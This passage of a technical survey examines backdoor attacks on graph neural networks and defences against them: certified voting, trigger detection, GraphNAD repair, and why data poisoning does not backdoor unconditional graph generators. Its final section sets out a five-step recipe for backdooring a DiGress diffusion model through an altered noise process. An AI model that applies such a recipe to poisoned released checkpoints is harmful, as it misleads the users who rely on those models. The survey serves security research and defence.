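
Random sampling gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability. *GNNCert* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) removes this uncertainty by dividing the graph in a fixed way. Li and Wang (2025) describe the procedure in *AGNNCert*. A hash function, which always turns the same input into the same random-looking number, assigns each edge to one of several groups according to the two nodes it connects. Each group forms a subgraph, the classifier labels every subgraph, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

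Adding or deleting an edge changes only one subgraph, and so at most one vote. If there are 29 subgraphs and the vote is 25 to 4, changing ten edges could at worst make it 15 to 14, so the result is guaranteed to stay the same. GNNCert extends this to node features by hashing the nodes as well, and again guarantees the result if the attacker changes the features of few enough nodes.

The obstacle is again the size of the trigger. Planting the default trigger in a typical Twitter graph changes about 38 edges. To guarantee the result against that many changes, the defender would need at least 77 subgraphs and a unanimous vote. Each subgraph would have only about 13 of the original 1,020 edges, and the classifier would have to label every subgraph correctly.

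Unlike GNNCert, AGNNCert covers attacks that add nodes, such as BadImplant. One version of AGNNCert also limits the damage from a new node with many edges. It treats each edge as two one-way connections and groups these into subgraphs by the node they start from. A new node can then send information to its neighbours in only one subgraph, however many edges it has. Each BadImplant trigger in the larger Reddit dataset has about 39 nodes and 148 edges, so it would count as about 39 changes under this version instead of about 150.

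That is still more changes than these methods can usually handle. Li and Wang measure certified accuracy, the share of test graphs that the vote is guaranteed to label correctly after a given number of changes. For graph classification, it was about 60% at ten changes. Triggers of three or four nodes, such as those of GTA and Motif-Backdoor, could involve no more than ten changes.

Both methods were designed for adversarial examples, where the attacker changes only the test graph. As with subsampling, the mathematics also applies to a backdoored classifier, but poisoned training could make the vote wrong or narrow its margin even before the attacker adds the trigger.

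#### Certifying the training data

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to training. Its method, PGNNCert, divides every training graph into $S$ subgraphs and trains $S$ separate classifiers, the first on the first subgraph of every graph, the second on the second, and so on. At test time it divides the new graph the same way, and each classifier votes based on its own subgraph. Changing one edge in the training data affects at most one classifier.

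If the winning label has $n_a$ votes and the runner-up has $n_b$, the result stays the same as long as the attacker has altered no more than

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_a - n_b - \mathbb{1}(y_a > y_b)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

classifiers, where the last term in the numerator is 1 or 0 and accounts for how the method breaks ties. For a graph that contains a trigger, this means that the vote is the same as it would have been with clean training data. The trigger may still mislead the classifiers, but only as much as it would have misled clean ones.

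The limit applies to the total number of edges changed across the whole training set. Zhang and colleagues' default attack on the Twitter dataset changes about 38 edges in each of 49 graphs, or roughly 1,900 in total, which would probably affect every classifier unless there were thousands of them.

Changed labels are a bigger problem. Li and colleagues' threat model lets the attacker alter edges, nodes and features, but not labels. Each subgraph takes the label of the graph it comes from, so one relabelled graph puts a false label into the training data of all $S$ classifiers. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to most attacks on graph classifiers. It fits clean-label attacks better. Sun and Dai's smallest attack altered one atom in each of two or three training graphs, which might be few enough changes to certify.

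*Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* also extends voting to federated training, where several malicious clients can each plant one piece of a trigger. Its defense limits how many votes such an attack can change by dividing the graphs, though in a different way from GNNCert.

These guarantees all hold even if the attacker knows the defence, including its hash function and number of subgraphs. Such an attacker still can't change the result without exceeding the limit, but realistic triggers often exceed it.

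### Searching the training data for triggers

A defender who has the training graphs can try to find the poisoned ones and delete them. Zhang and colleagues' default triggers are denser than the average graph in all three of their datasets, so the obvious approach is to look for dense subgraphs. They tested this with an existing search method, and even supplied the number of nodes in the trigger.

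| | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of triggers found | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| ASR, no defence | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| ASR after removing the dense subgraphs' edges | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Clean accuracy, no defence | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Clean accuracy after removing those edges | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The search fails because ordinary graphs also contain many dense subgraphs. A completely random graph with 63 nodes and the average density of the Twitter data would contain, on average, about six million sets of 13 nodes at least as dense as the trigger. Real social networks tend to be more clustered than random graphs, so they probably contain even more. The method therefore deletes mostly genuine structure, which explains the large loss of accuracy. An attacker who knew about the search could also choose a sparser trigger.

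#### Using explanations to find poisoned graphs

Another approach is to run GNNExplainer on the trained classifier for each training graph. The tool gradually adjusts a weight for every node and edge until it finds a small subgraph that accounts for the prediction. Downer and colleagues found that these explanatory subgraphs often include parts of the trigger but are too inconsistent to use alone. They therefore combine seven measurements:

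| Measurement | What it captures | Expected in a poisoned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction confidence | Highest label probability when the classifier sees only the explanatory subgraph | Higher |
| Explainability score | Change in the prediction without the subgraph, minus the change with only the subgraph | Higher |
| Connectivity | Number of edges among the subgraph's nodes, relative to the number of nodes | Higher |
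| Subgraph degree variance | How much node degrees vary within the subgraph | Higher |
| Graph degree variance | How much node degrees vary in the whole graph | Higher |
| Elbow | The step at which the explainer's loss falls fastest | Earlier |
| Curvature | How far that loss has fallen by then | Larger |

The last two are based on the idea that a trigger is an unusually simple explanation, so GNNExplainer should find it quickly. The pattern reverses with weak triggers, so Downer and colleagues use the distance from the average clean graph for both.

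The defender needs some graphs known to be clean, 50 by default, to learn the normal range of each measurement. A measurement is suspicious if it falls below the 25th percentile of the clean values or above the 75th, depending on the expected direction. The detector flags a graph if enough of its measurements are suspicious, and Downer and colleagues recommend requiring two. Using only 20 clean graphs reduced performance slightly.

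The table gives the average F1 score for each attack at the best number of required measurements. F1 combines the share of poisoned graphs that the detector finds with the share of flagged graphs that are actually poisoned. The "best earlier method" is the better of two detectors that also use explanations.

| Attack | Seven measurements | Best earlier method | Flagging every graph (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
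| Random subgraph | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Random subgraph on the least important nodes | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| TRAP | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Motif-Backdoor | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Clean-label random subgraph | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Attack designed to evade the detector | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

The last column is an estimate from the published accuracies. When the detector requires all seven measurements, it flags almost nothing, so its accuracy should be close to the share of clean graphs in the test. That accuracy is 53% for random triggers and 13% for clean-label ones. The tests therefore seem to have contained a far larger share of poisoned graphs than the 20% Downer and colleagues report poisoning, and a high F1 score is easier to get when most graphs are poisoned. For clean-label attacks, flagging every graph would apparently have earned a higher F1 score than the detector.

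The results for random triggers are more convincing. A detector that found 80% of poisoned graphs and wrongly flagged 20% of clean ones would be 80% accurate, close to the published 81%. On the Twitter training set, where 5% of graphs are poisoned, the same detector would find about 39 of the 49 poisoned graphs but also flag about 188 clean ones. False alarms are hard to avoid with these thresholds because about a quarter of clean graphs will cross each one.

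Losing 188 clean graphs might be acceptable, but the ten remaining poisoned graphs are a greater concern. They make up about 1% of the data, and Sun and Dai's rare-node attack succeeded at least 72% of the time at that poisoning rate. Downer and colleagues measured only detection and did not retrain a classifier after removing the flagged graphs.

Downer and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the detector. This attacker trains a network to add edges that GNNExplainer will rate as unimportant, while repeatedly retraining a substitute classifier on the poisoned graphs. The detector's average F1 score was 0.72, against 0.81 for random triggers. At a 20% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 66% for random triggers, so evading the detector made the attack only slightly less successful. They also planned to test GTA but couldn't because of problems with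 its source code.

### Repairing a trained classifier

Someone who downloads a trained model could first check whether it has a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, a method developed for image classifiers, searches for the smallest change that would make the model misclassify its inputs. Downer and colleagues note that when Xi and colleagues adapted it to graphs, it had difficulty distinguishing models backdoored with GTA from clean ones. This is likely in part because GTA makes a different trigger for each graph, so there may be no single change to find.

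The user could also assume the model has a backdoor and fine-tune it, which means continuing to train it on clean graphs. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* on models backdoored with GTA, using the PROTEINS dataset. The attack success rate averaged 94% before fine-tuning. The table shows the rate after fine-tuning with different amounts of clean data, given as a share of the dataset.

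| Clean data | GCN | GAT | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 86% | 42% |
| 10% | 80% | 63% | 36% |
| 15% | 72% | 58% | 27% |
| 20% | 63% | 39% | 23% |

GAT is a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Zhang, Sun and colleagues summarise these results as showing that fine-tuning needs 20% clean data to bring the success rate below 25%, but this is true only for GIN.

The backdoor survives fine-tuning on clean graphs because a rule that responds only to the trigger does not affect the loss on those graphs, as in the toy calculation for the Twitter data. Fine-tuning therefore provides almost no signal to remove the rule and weakens it only as a side effect of other changes to the weights.

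#### Copying attention from a fine-tuned model

GraphNAD, proposed by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, uses about 3% clean data, or about 33 graphs for PROTEINS. It makes two copies of the backdoored model, a teacher and a student. It fine-tunes the teacher on the clean graphs for ten epochs, then trains the student to imitate the teacher's internal behaviour on the same graphs for 30 epochs.

The student imitates the teacher's "attention", which here means how strongly each layer of the network responds to each node. For node $v$ in a layer with $C$ channels, it is

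$$A_v = \frac{\deg(v)}{\max_u \deg(u)} \sum_{i=1}^{C} \lvert F_i(v)\rvert^{2}$$

where $F_i(v)$ is the node's value in channel $i$. Squaring the values exaggerates the differences between nodes, and the degree term gives more weight to well-connected ones. The student's loss has three parts:

- the cross-entropy on the clean graphs,
- the distance between the teacher's and student's attention in each layer,
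- the difference between how the two models transform the graph from one layer to another.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues compared GraphNAD with three other defences on four datasets: PROTEINS, COLLAB, AIDS and Fingerprint. They used three attacks, namely GTA, Motif-Backdoor and the random-subgraph attack. Averaging the published results over the 12 combinations gives:

| Defence | What it does | ASR | Clean accuracy |
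|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 86% | 78% |
| Prune | Removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features | 60% | 59% |
| Randomized smoothing | Removes nodes and edges at random | 62% | 68% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | Uses gradient ascent to unlearn the trigger | 22% | 66% |
| GraphNAD | Copies a fine-tuned teacher's attention | 1% | 76% |

GraphNAD kept the attack success rate below 5% in every combination, and below 10% with only 1% clean data. The other defences sometimes raised the rate. On PROTEINS, randomized smoothing increased Motif-Backdoor's success rate from 43% to 78%, perhaps because the damaged graphs looked more like the target class.

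#### Does GraphNAD only remove the backdoor?

It isn't obvious why copying this teacher works so well, because the teacher is itself a backdoored model, and fine-tuning it on so little data leaves much of the backdoor in place. Zhang, Sun and colleagues argue that attention magnifies small differences between the two models that are otherwise hard to see on clean graphs. In one experiment, the backdoor's success rate was 39% without either of the extra losses, 10% with only the layer-to-layer loss, 4% with only the attention loss and 0.6% with both. This shows that the losses help, but not why the student ends up with less of a backdoor than its teacher probably has.

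The attack success rates may be too low. After GraphNAD removed the random-subgraph backdoor on PROTEINS, the model had an accuracy of 71%, yet it gave the target label to only 1.5% of triggered graphs from the other class. An ordinary classifier with that accuracy would make this mistake more often. If the repaired model gave the target label just as rarely to untriggered graphs from that class, it would have to miss about 69% of the proteins in the target class. Alternatively, it may have learned to treat the trigger as evidence against the target label. Comparing the repaired model with a clean one on the same triggered graphs would help to settle this.

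Zhang, Sun and colleagues also tried repairing models trained on the AIDS dataset with molecules from other datasets, for defenders who have no data from the original task. In four of the six cases, the attack success rate fell to about 1% or less, but accuracy also fell, from at least 98% to between 81% and 91%. Some of these models were therefore little better than always guessing the larger class, which would give 80% accuracy on this dataset.

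Zhang, Sun and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about GraphNAD. This attacker modified GTA so that the backdoored model's attention resembled a clean model's, leaving less for the repair to correct. GraphNAD still lowered the attack's success rate to between 0% and 8%. Accuracy fell by about one point on AIDS and Fingerprint, but by 10 points on PROTEINS and 12 on COLLAB, which is more than the minimal loss they describe. An attacker might therefore be able to make the repair reduce accuracy substantially, but not prevent the repair.

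GraphNAD's developers designed it for networks with about three layers and expect it to work less well on shallower ones. All three attacks in the main comparison were designed to change labels or to tamper with a pretrained model, so it is uncertain how well GraphNAD would remove a clean-label backdoor.

### Newer defences for node classifiers

Several recent defences protect models that label single nodes in one large graph, and their results don't carry over directly to whole-graph classifiers. *DMGNN* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) looks for the smallest part of a graph whose removal would change a prediction, then deletes the parts most likely to be triggers. The paper reports that three existing attacks succeed about 5% of the time against this defence. The idea could apply to whole graphs, but the paper mainly covers node classification.

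Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, observe that a trigger must have enough influence to outweigh a node's ordinary neighbours. An attacker can get this influence from many trigger nodes or from a few very powerful ones. Their defence, PRAETORIAN, looks for both. It hides each node's features and measures how well a separate network can reconstruct them from the surrounding nodes, since the repetitive patterns in large triggers are easy to reconstruct. It also measures how much hiding a node changes the predictions for its neighbours.

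PRAETORIAN reduced the average attack success rate to 0.55% across four node-classification datasets and lowered accuracy by 0.62 points. Yang, Tang and colleagues also tested five attacks designed to evade it. On the Cora citation network, attackers could reach a success rate of 80% or more only by adding many conspicuous trigger nodes. The clean-label versions reached at most 18.1%.

The influence measurement has no direct equivalent in a graph classifier, which makes one prediction for the whole graph and none for a node's neighbours. One could instead measure how much each node affects the graph's label, but with large triggers each node might have only a small effect. Yang, Tang and colleagues explicitly leave graph-level defences out of their comparison.

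*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (Pan et al., 2026) addresses triggers that change only node features. Pan and colleagues found that RIGBD, an earlier defence that removes edges and looks for large changes in the predictions, kept the success rates of subgraph attacks below 15%. SPEAR alters features and leaves every edge in place. Removing edges reveals little about such a trigger, and SPEAR's success rate against RIGBD stayed above 60%, and above 89% on most datasets.

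CoGBD, a defence for node classifiers, checks whether each node's features fit those of its neighbours, and it reduces the success of both subgraph and feature attacks. A similar check for graph classifiers might find ABARC's altered features or SCLBA's rare atoms. It would probably be less useful on the Twitter graphs, where a node's only feature is its degree.

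## Why planting a subgraph in the training data does not backdoor an unconditional generator

Every attack on graph classifiers described so far, including the clean-label ones, requires an input graph that can contain the trigger and training labels that the classifier can learn to associate with it. An unconditional generator has neither, because it starts from random noise and trains on unlabelled graphs. If an attacker plants a subgraph in some of those training graphs, the generator learns only that some graphs contain it.

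Theoretical work on backdoors in generative models also assumes that the model takes an input. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) treats a generator as a model of an output *Y* given an input *X*. The attacker adds a trigger to *X* and pairs it with an output of their choice. Without *X*, the attacker has nothing to add the trigger to or pair the output with.

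### What each model has to learn

A classifier can ignore most of a graph and rely on any feature that helps to predict one label, even one as crude as the local density that the Twitter classifier seems to have used. A generator has to account for the whole graph. The discrete diffusion model introduced in *DiGress* (2022) trains a network on noised graphs. For each one, the network predicts the original type of every node and every node pair, and its loss is

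$$\sum_{i} \text{CE}\big(x_i,\hat p_i\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i<j} \text{CE}\big(e_{ij},\hat p_{ij}\big)$$

where $x_i$ and $e_{ij}$ are the original node and edge types, $\hat p$ is the network's prediction, CE is the cross-entropy and $\lambda$ sets how much the edges count. If an attacker has planted two bonds in a 20-atom molecule, those bonds are the correct answers in two of its 190 pair terms.

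In the relabelling attack on Twitter, the classifier learned the trigger because the trigger resolved the conflict between the false labels and the rest of the graphs. Planting a subgraph in a generator's training data creates no such conflict, because each graph is its own training target. The planted bonds may be hard to predict at first because they are rare. The network lowers its loss on them by learning how often they occur and which other parts of a graph they occur with.

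### The poisoned share

This leads to a simple prediction. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the training graphs is poisoned. The training data then follows the distribution

$$p_{\text{train}} = (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{clean}} + \pi\,p_{\text{poisoned}}$$

and a generator that fits the data perfectly produces graphs from exactly this mixture. If a share $c$ of clean graphs already contains the subgraph, it will appear in $\pi + (1-\pi)c$ of the generated graphs. With a poisoning rate of 5% and a subgraph that never occurs naturally, a user who generates 10,000 molecules will get about 500 that contain it.

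The attacker cannot choose which 500 generated graphs contain the subgraph, or raise the share on demand, because nothing in the generator's input corresponds to the subgraph. To match the 82% success rate that Zhang and colleagues reached on Twitter with the same poisoning rate, an attacker would have to poison about 82% of the generator's data, and every user would see the result.

The outcome is better described as contamination than as a backdoor, though it could still do harm. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) proposes an attack of this general kind that alters only the training data and aims for fine control over the distribution of the model's outputs. According to that paper, all existing backdoor attacks on generative models need some control over training, because they change the loss function or pair data.

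#### When generators exaggerate the poison

Real generators don't fit their data perfectly, and image models can produce a planted pattern more often than the training data would suggest. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) trained image diffusion models on poisoned data without changing the training procedure. They stamped a pattern on pictures of other objects and captioned them "A photo of a garbage truck". With 10% of the training set poisoned, 73.4% of the images generated from that caption contained the pattern.

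The 73.4% should be compared with about 50%, not 10%. The dataset has ten classes of roughly equal size, so about a tenth of the pictures showed real garbage trucks, and the attack added about as many stamped pictures with the same caption. Roughly half of the training pictures with that caption therefore had the pattern. An increase from about 50% to 73% is still a large departure from the prediction.

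Guidance may explain part of the increase. It makes a conditional model exaggerate whatever distinguishes images with a given caption from images in general. Here the pattern occurred only with the garbage-truck caption, so guidance would exaggerate it. An unconditional generator has no captions, so it would not exaggerate a planted subgraph in this way. But guidance may not explain all of the increase, and a graph generator could over-produce a planted subgraph for other reasons, such as memorising poisoned graphs that appear many times in the data.

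The images also show that a generator can separate a planted pattern from the pictures it came with. In 19.4% of the outputs, the pattern appeared on a garbage truck, although no real garbage truck in the training data had it. A graph generator might likewise put the attacker's subgraph into molecules unlike the poisoned ones. Overproducing the subgraph in either kind of molecule would make the contamination more visible, but it would not give the attacker a way to trigger it.

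### How DiGress adds noise

In a diffusion model trained in the usual way, the noising process prevents the generator from learning to connect a subgraph in the starting noise with the poisoned graphs. An attacker who controls the starting noise therefore cannot plant the subgraph there as a trigger.

At each step of DiGress's forward process, every node and edge type either stays as it is, with probability $\alpha$, or the process redraws it at random. The redraw follows the frequencies $m$ of the types in the training data. As a matrix whose rows are the old types and whose columns are the new ones, a step is

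$$Q = \alpha I + (1-\alpha)\mathbf{1}m'$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and $m'$ is the row of frequencies.

Suppose that 72% of node pairs have no bond, 26% have a single bond, 1.9% a double bond and 0.1% a triple bond. These figures are illustrative, though molecular graphs tend to have few bonds and very few triple ones. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, a triple bond becomes "none" with probability 0.072, single with probability 0.026 and double with probability 0.0019. It remains triple with probability 0.9001, slightly more than $\alpha$, because a redraw occasionally produces a triple bond again.

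#### Why the starting graph drops out

Over two steps, the combined effect is the product of two such matrices. Since the frequencies add up to 1, $m'\mathbf{1} = 1$, and so $(\mathbf{1}m')(\mathbf{1}m') = \mathbf{1}m'$. Multiplying out gives

$$Q_1Q_2 = \alpha_1\alpha_2 I + (1-\alpha_1\alpha_2)\mathbf{1}m'$$

This has the same form as a single step, so the argument repeats for any number of steps. After $t$ steps the matrix is

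$$\bar Q_t = \bar\alpha_t I + (1-\bar\alpha_t)\mathbf{1}m', \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_t$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ is the probability that the process has never redrawn a given type. One redraw removes all influence of the original type, so $\bar\alpha_t$ is also the share of the original signal that is left.

As $\bar\alpha_t$ falls to zero, $\bar Q_t$ approaches $\mathbf{1}m'$, whose rows are all the same. If $x$ is a one-hot row vector encoding a type, then $x\mathbf{1}m' = m'$, so a triple bond and a missing bond end up with the same distribution. *ProtoGuide* (2026), which builds on DiGress, writes the noising of a whole graph as a product over nodes and pairs, because each type changes independently of the others. So when every type has lost all trace of its original value, the whole graph has too. Generation starts from this limit distribution.

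Zaghen, Madeira and colleagues (2025) studied DiGress's noising process in *Graph Discrete Diffusion* and found that it gradually shifts graphs towards a random graph whose density depends on the noise model. With the frequencies above, 28% of node pairs have a bond in the limit, compared with 75% if each redraw gave all four types the same probability. In both cases, the limit does not depend on the starting graph.

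#### Two traces that remain

The limit distribution depends on the whole training set, since $m$ comes from it. Planting two triple bonds in 5% of a set of 20-atom molecules adds about 0.0005 to the frequency of triple bonds, or half of the 0.001 in this example. This makes triple bonds slightly more common in the starting noise of every generated molecule, so the attacker has nothing to activate.

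The number of nodes is an exception because a user can supply it as an input. DiGress's noise changes node and edge types but doesn't add or remove nodes, and generation begins by choosing a size. An attacker could plant a subgraph only in training molecules with, say, 37 atoms. A generator that fitted this data well would then produce the subgraph mostly when asked for 37 atoms. This trigger would be crude, because anyone generating molecules of all sizes would also set it off whenever that size came up by chance.

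### How long a planted trigger survives

The trigger is lost gradually. If two planted triple bonds share an atom, each is still a triple bond after $t$ steps with probability $\bar\alpha_t + (1-\bar\alpha_t) \times 0.001$, and both are with the square of that probability. The last column of the table gives the percentage of all adjacent triple-bond pairs visible at that noise level that are in poisoned molecules. It assumes 20-atom molecules, a 5% poisoning rate and independent bonds in everything the attacker did not plant.

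| Signal left | One planted bond is triple | Both are triple | Visible triggers that are in poisoned molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 93% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 82% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 24% |
| 1% | 0.011 | 0.0001 | 6% |
| 0% | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 5% |

When half the signal remains, the trigger is good evidence that the original molecule was poisoned, and the network can learn to restore it. When 1% remains, the trigger is almost no evidence of poisoning, and when none remains, it is no evidence at all. Two adjacent triple bonds appear by chance in about one in 300 fully noised molecules, but only 5% of those molecules were originally poisoned, the same share as among the rest.

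DiGress adds noise on what *ProtoGuide* describes as a cosine schedule. Half the signal remains about halfway through noising, and 1% remains about 94% of the way through. The network is therefore trained on plenty of recognisable triggers, but mainly at the low-noise steps, which come last in generation. Most triggers that an attacker planted in the starting noise would disappear early in generation, before it reached those steps.

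The middle rows also show how an untampered generator produces the subgraph. As it removes noise, some triple bonds appear by chance. If two of them are adjacent once the graph is fairly clear, the network treats them as part of a poisoned molecule and tends to keep them. Over many generated molecules, the share containing the subgraph should be about the same as the poisoned share of the training data.

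The attacker also cannot mark the trigger by putting it in particular rows of the noise matrix, because DiGress is permutation equivariant. Reordering the nodes of its input only reorders the nodes of its output in the same way.

### An experiment with ordinary noising

Wang and colleagues compared simple planting with their own attack, which keeps the trigger in place throughout noising. For simple planting, they inserted the trigger once in each poisoned training graph and then let the normal forward process act on the whole graph. The attack success rate of simple planting was at most 5% on all three of their molecular datasets: QM9, which contains very small organic molecules, and MOSES and GuacaMol, which contain larger drug-like ones.

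The argument leads us to expect a rate this low, but the experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the generated molecule is chemically invalid. Planted bonds can easily make a molecule invalid. For example, a carbon atom with two triple bonds would need six bonds, and carbon forms only four. However, generators also make invalid molecules without any attack. Wang and colleagues' clean model did so 17% of the time on MOSES. *DiGress* reports validity of 99.0% on QM9, 85.7% on MOSES and 85.2% on GuacaMol, so about one molecule in seven was invalid on the two larger datasets.

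If the success rate were the share of invalid molecules, planting the trigger would have cut that share on MOSES from 17% to 5% or less, and it is hard to see why adding impossible bonds to the training data would do that. Perhaps the success rate counts only some invalid molecules, or excludes those a clean model would also have generated, or the two figures come from different test conditions; the 5% would mean something different in each case.

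The result on QM9 is easier to interpret because the base rate is only about 1%. A few per cent of invalid molecules would roughly match the poisoned share. However, the success rate does not rise with the poisoning rate, though it should if the generator were reproducing the poisoned share of its data. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this if the test was reasonably large. With 1,000 generated molecules, a rate of 5% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, small enough to distinguish it from 1%. The generator may have failed to learn the rare subgraph, or learned it and produced it in molecules that did not count as successes.

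A better test would count generated graphs that contain the planted subgraph, whether or not they are valid. It would compare a clean model with models poisoned at several rates, starting generation both from ordinary noise and from noise with the subgraph planted in it. If the argument above is right, the share of a poisoned model's graphs that contain the subgraph would follow the poisoning rate and be almost the same for both kinds of noise. Ye and colleagues, whose target is a chosen subgraph, include a control of this sort for their text-guided generator, in which they plant the subgraph without a trigger in the caption.

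#### Invalid molecules as poison

Using invalid molecules may also hinder an attacker who can only contribute data. Doan (2026), in *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission*, points out that before anyone trains on real molecular datasets, software parses each record, tests whether the molecule is chemically possible and compares the graph with a text description of the same molecule. A carbon with two triple bonds would normally fail these checks, so most of the poison might never reach the generator.

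Doan's work concerns classifiers, where an attacker can get past the checks by attaching chemically possible groups. Chemically valid poisoned molecules would also pass these checks in a generator's training data, but the molecules the generator produced as a result would be valid too, so Wang and colleagues' measure of success would not count them.

The checks are imperfect. In DiGress, about 20% of GuacaMol's training molecules fail conversion to graphs and back to SMILES, a text notation for molecules. A molecule can therefore fail because the graph format leaves out information, as well as because its chemistry is impossible.

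### Other kinds of generator

The prediction about the poisoned share applies to any generator that learns to imitate its training data. The argument about noise is narrower, but it also applies to latent diffusion models and to models that add Gaussian noise, such as ConGress, a variant described in the DiGress paper, because they too shrink the original signal to nothing before generation starts.

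Planting a subgraph in the training data also fails to backdoor a generative adversarial network, but for a different reason. Training never pairs a particular noise vector with a particular graph, so an attacker who controls only the data can't choose which vectors produce the planted subgraph. Some vectors will produce it, and someone with the trained model could find them by trial and error. But anyone who can feed chosen vectors to the victim's generator could get any rare output from a clean model in much the same way.

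The case is less clear for variational autoencoders and normalizing flows, which map each training graph to its own region or point in the space of random vectors. Poisoned graphs may end up close together in that space. An attacker who knew the region and could choose the generator's random vector would then have something like a trigger, despite having altered only the data. Ordinary random vectors would still land in the region at about the poisoning rate, so the subgraph would also appear in normal use.

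Work on image generators suggests that it is hard to hide a target without interfering in training. In *The Devil is in the GAN*, Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021) require a successful backdoor to meet two conditions. The generator must produce the attacker's outputs from trigger noise, and it must produce only normal data from ordinary noise. They prove that if the attacker's outputs never occur in normal data, both conditions can hold only if ordinary sampling has zero probability of drawing trigger noise. Plain data poisoning, which they dismiss as a naive attack, fails the second condition because it makes the generator produce the attacker's examples from ordinary noise.

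Their own attacks use a special loss function, and the other attacks in this line of work either do the same or change the model in some other way. In *BAAAN* (2020), the trigger is a single altered value in the noise vector, and the adversary trains the network to respond to it. Pan and colleagues list five earlier attacks on image diffusion models, all of which changed the training objective. The three that cover unconditional models also changed the sampling process.

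Wang and colleagues' comparison seems to be the only published test of simple planting on an unconditional graph generator, and it covers only discrete diffusion. Autoregressive models would be the most interesting to test next. Because a model such as GraphRNN builds a graph step by step, a chemist could give it part of a molecule to complete, and that input could contain a trigger. If the training data always followed one rare fragment with another, the model could learn to add the second fragment whenever a user supplied the first. The same model would be vulnerable to this attack only when completing a graph, not when generating one from scratch.

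## Backdooring a discrete graph diffusion model through its noise process

A subgraph in the starting noise can work as a trigger only if the noising process doesn't erase it during training. Wang and colleagues therefore use DiGress's usual noising process for clean graphs and a separate one for poisoned graphs that keeps the trigger intact throughout. This requires control of the training code, which attackers have if they fine-tune the model themselves and release the checkpoint.

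The attack has five steps:

1. Plant the trigger in a small share of the training graphs, such as 5%.
2. Add noise to the poisoned graphs step by step, but put the trigger back after every step.
3. Let the rest of each poisoned graph drift towards a different limit distribution from the one for clean graphs.
4. Train a single network to denoise both kinds of graph.
5. To activate the backdoor, start generation from noise that the attacker controls.

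### The altered noising process

The attacker marks the trigger's place in each poisoned graph with a mask $M$, which is 1 for node pairs inside the trigger and 0 for all others. In the notation used for DiGress, one step for the edges is

$$E_t = (1-M)\odot \tilde E_t + M\odot E_{\text{trigger}}, \qquad \tilde E_t \sim E_{t-1}Q_t^{B}$$

The second part samples a noised version $\tilde E_t$ of the whole graph. The first part keeps the noised edge types outside the trigger and replaces those inside it with the trigger's original types ($\odot$ multiplies entry by entry). A second mask does the same for the node types.

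Because the noise changes each type independently, restoring the trigger after every step has the same effect as never adding noise to it. A nine-atom molecule has 36 node pairs. If the trigger has three atoms, its three pairs stay fixed and the other 33 gradually become random.

The matrix $Q_t^B$ has the same form as DiGress's, with a different set of type frequencies:

$$Q_t^B = \alpha_t I + (1-\alpha_t)\mathbf{1}m_B', \qquad m_B = (1-r)\,m + r\,u$$

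The poisoned frequencies $m_B$ are a blend of the clean frequencies $m$ and a second set $u$, with weight $r$ on $u$. When $r$ is 0, noising moves poisoned and clean graphs towards the same frequencies. A larger $r$ moves the frequencies they approach further apart. At the end of noising, a poisoned graph consists of the trigger and, everywhere else, random types drawn from $m_B$.

### Training on both kinds of graph

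The network's task doesn't change, and it still trains on DiGress's loss, $L$. The total is

$$\sum_{G\,\in\,D_{\text{clean}}} L\big(f_\theta(G_t),\,G\big) \;+\; \sum_{G^B\,\in\,D_{\text{poisoned}}} L\big(f_\theta(G_t^B),\,G^B\big)$$

where $G_t$ is a clean graph after $t$ ordinary steps and $G_t^B$ is a poisoned graph after $t$ masked steps. The first sum teaches the network to generate normal graphs, and the second teaches it to rebuild a poisoned graph around its trigger.

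In the earlier example of two adjacent triple bonds in 20-atom molecules, with ordinary noising and a 5% poisoning rate, poisoned molecules contained only 5% of the triggers visible at full noise. With the mask, every poisoned molecule still shows its trigger at full noise, while only about one clean molecule in 300 shows one by chance. Poisoned molecules then contain about 94% of visible triggers at every noise level, so the network can lower its loss by treating the trigger as real even when everything around it is random.

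The mask also helps hide the backdoor from ordinary users. In the masked version of the example, ordinary starting noise contains the trigger only about 0.3% of the time, so an ideal model would produce poisoned molecules at about that rate instead of the 5% expected from simple planting. The rate can't be zero, because DiGress's noise can produce any small subgraph by chance. The backdoor therefore can't exactly meet Rawat, Levacher and Sinn's condition for being perfectly hidden, which is that ordinary sampling never draws trigger noise.

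### Results on molecules

At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack success rate was 100% on QM9, 87% on MOSES and 85% on GuacaMol, compared with at most 5% for simple planting. The validity of molecules generated without the trigger hardly changed.

The attack succeeds when the model generates an invalid molecule, but on the two larger datasets clean models already do this about 17% of the time (MOSES) and 15% of the time (GuacaMol). If the success rate counts every invalid molecule, the backdoor accounts for about 70 percentage points of it on each of these two datasets. On QM9, clean models rarely generate invalid molecules, so nearly all of the 100% success rate comes from the attack.

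#### Invalid molecules as a target

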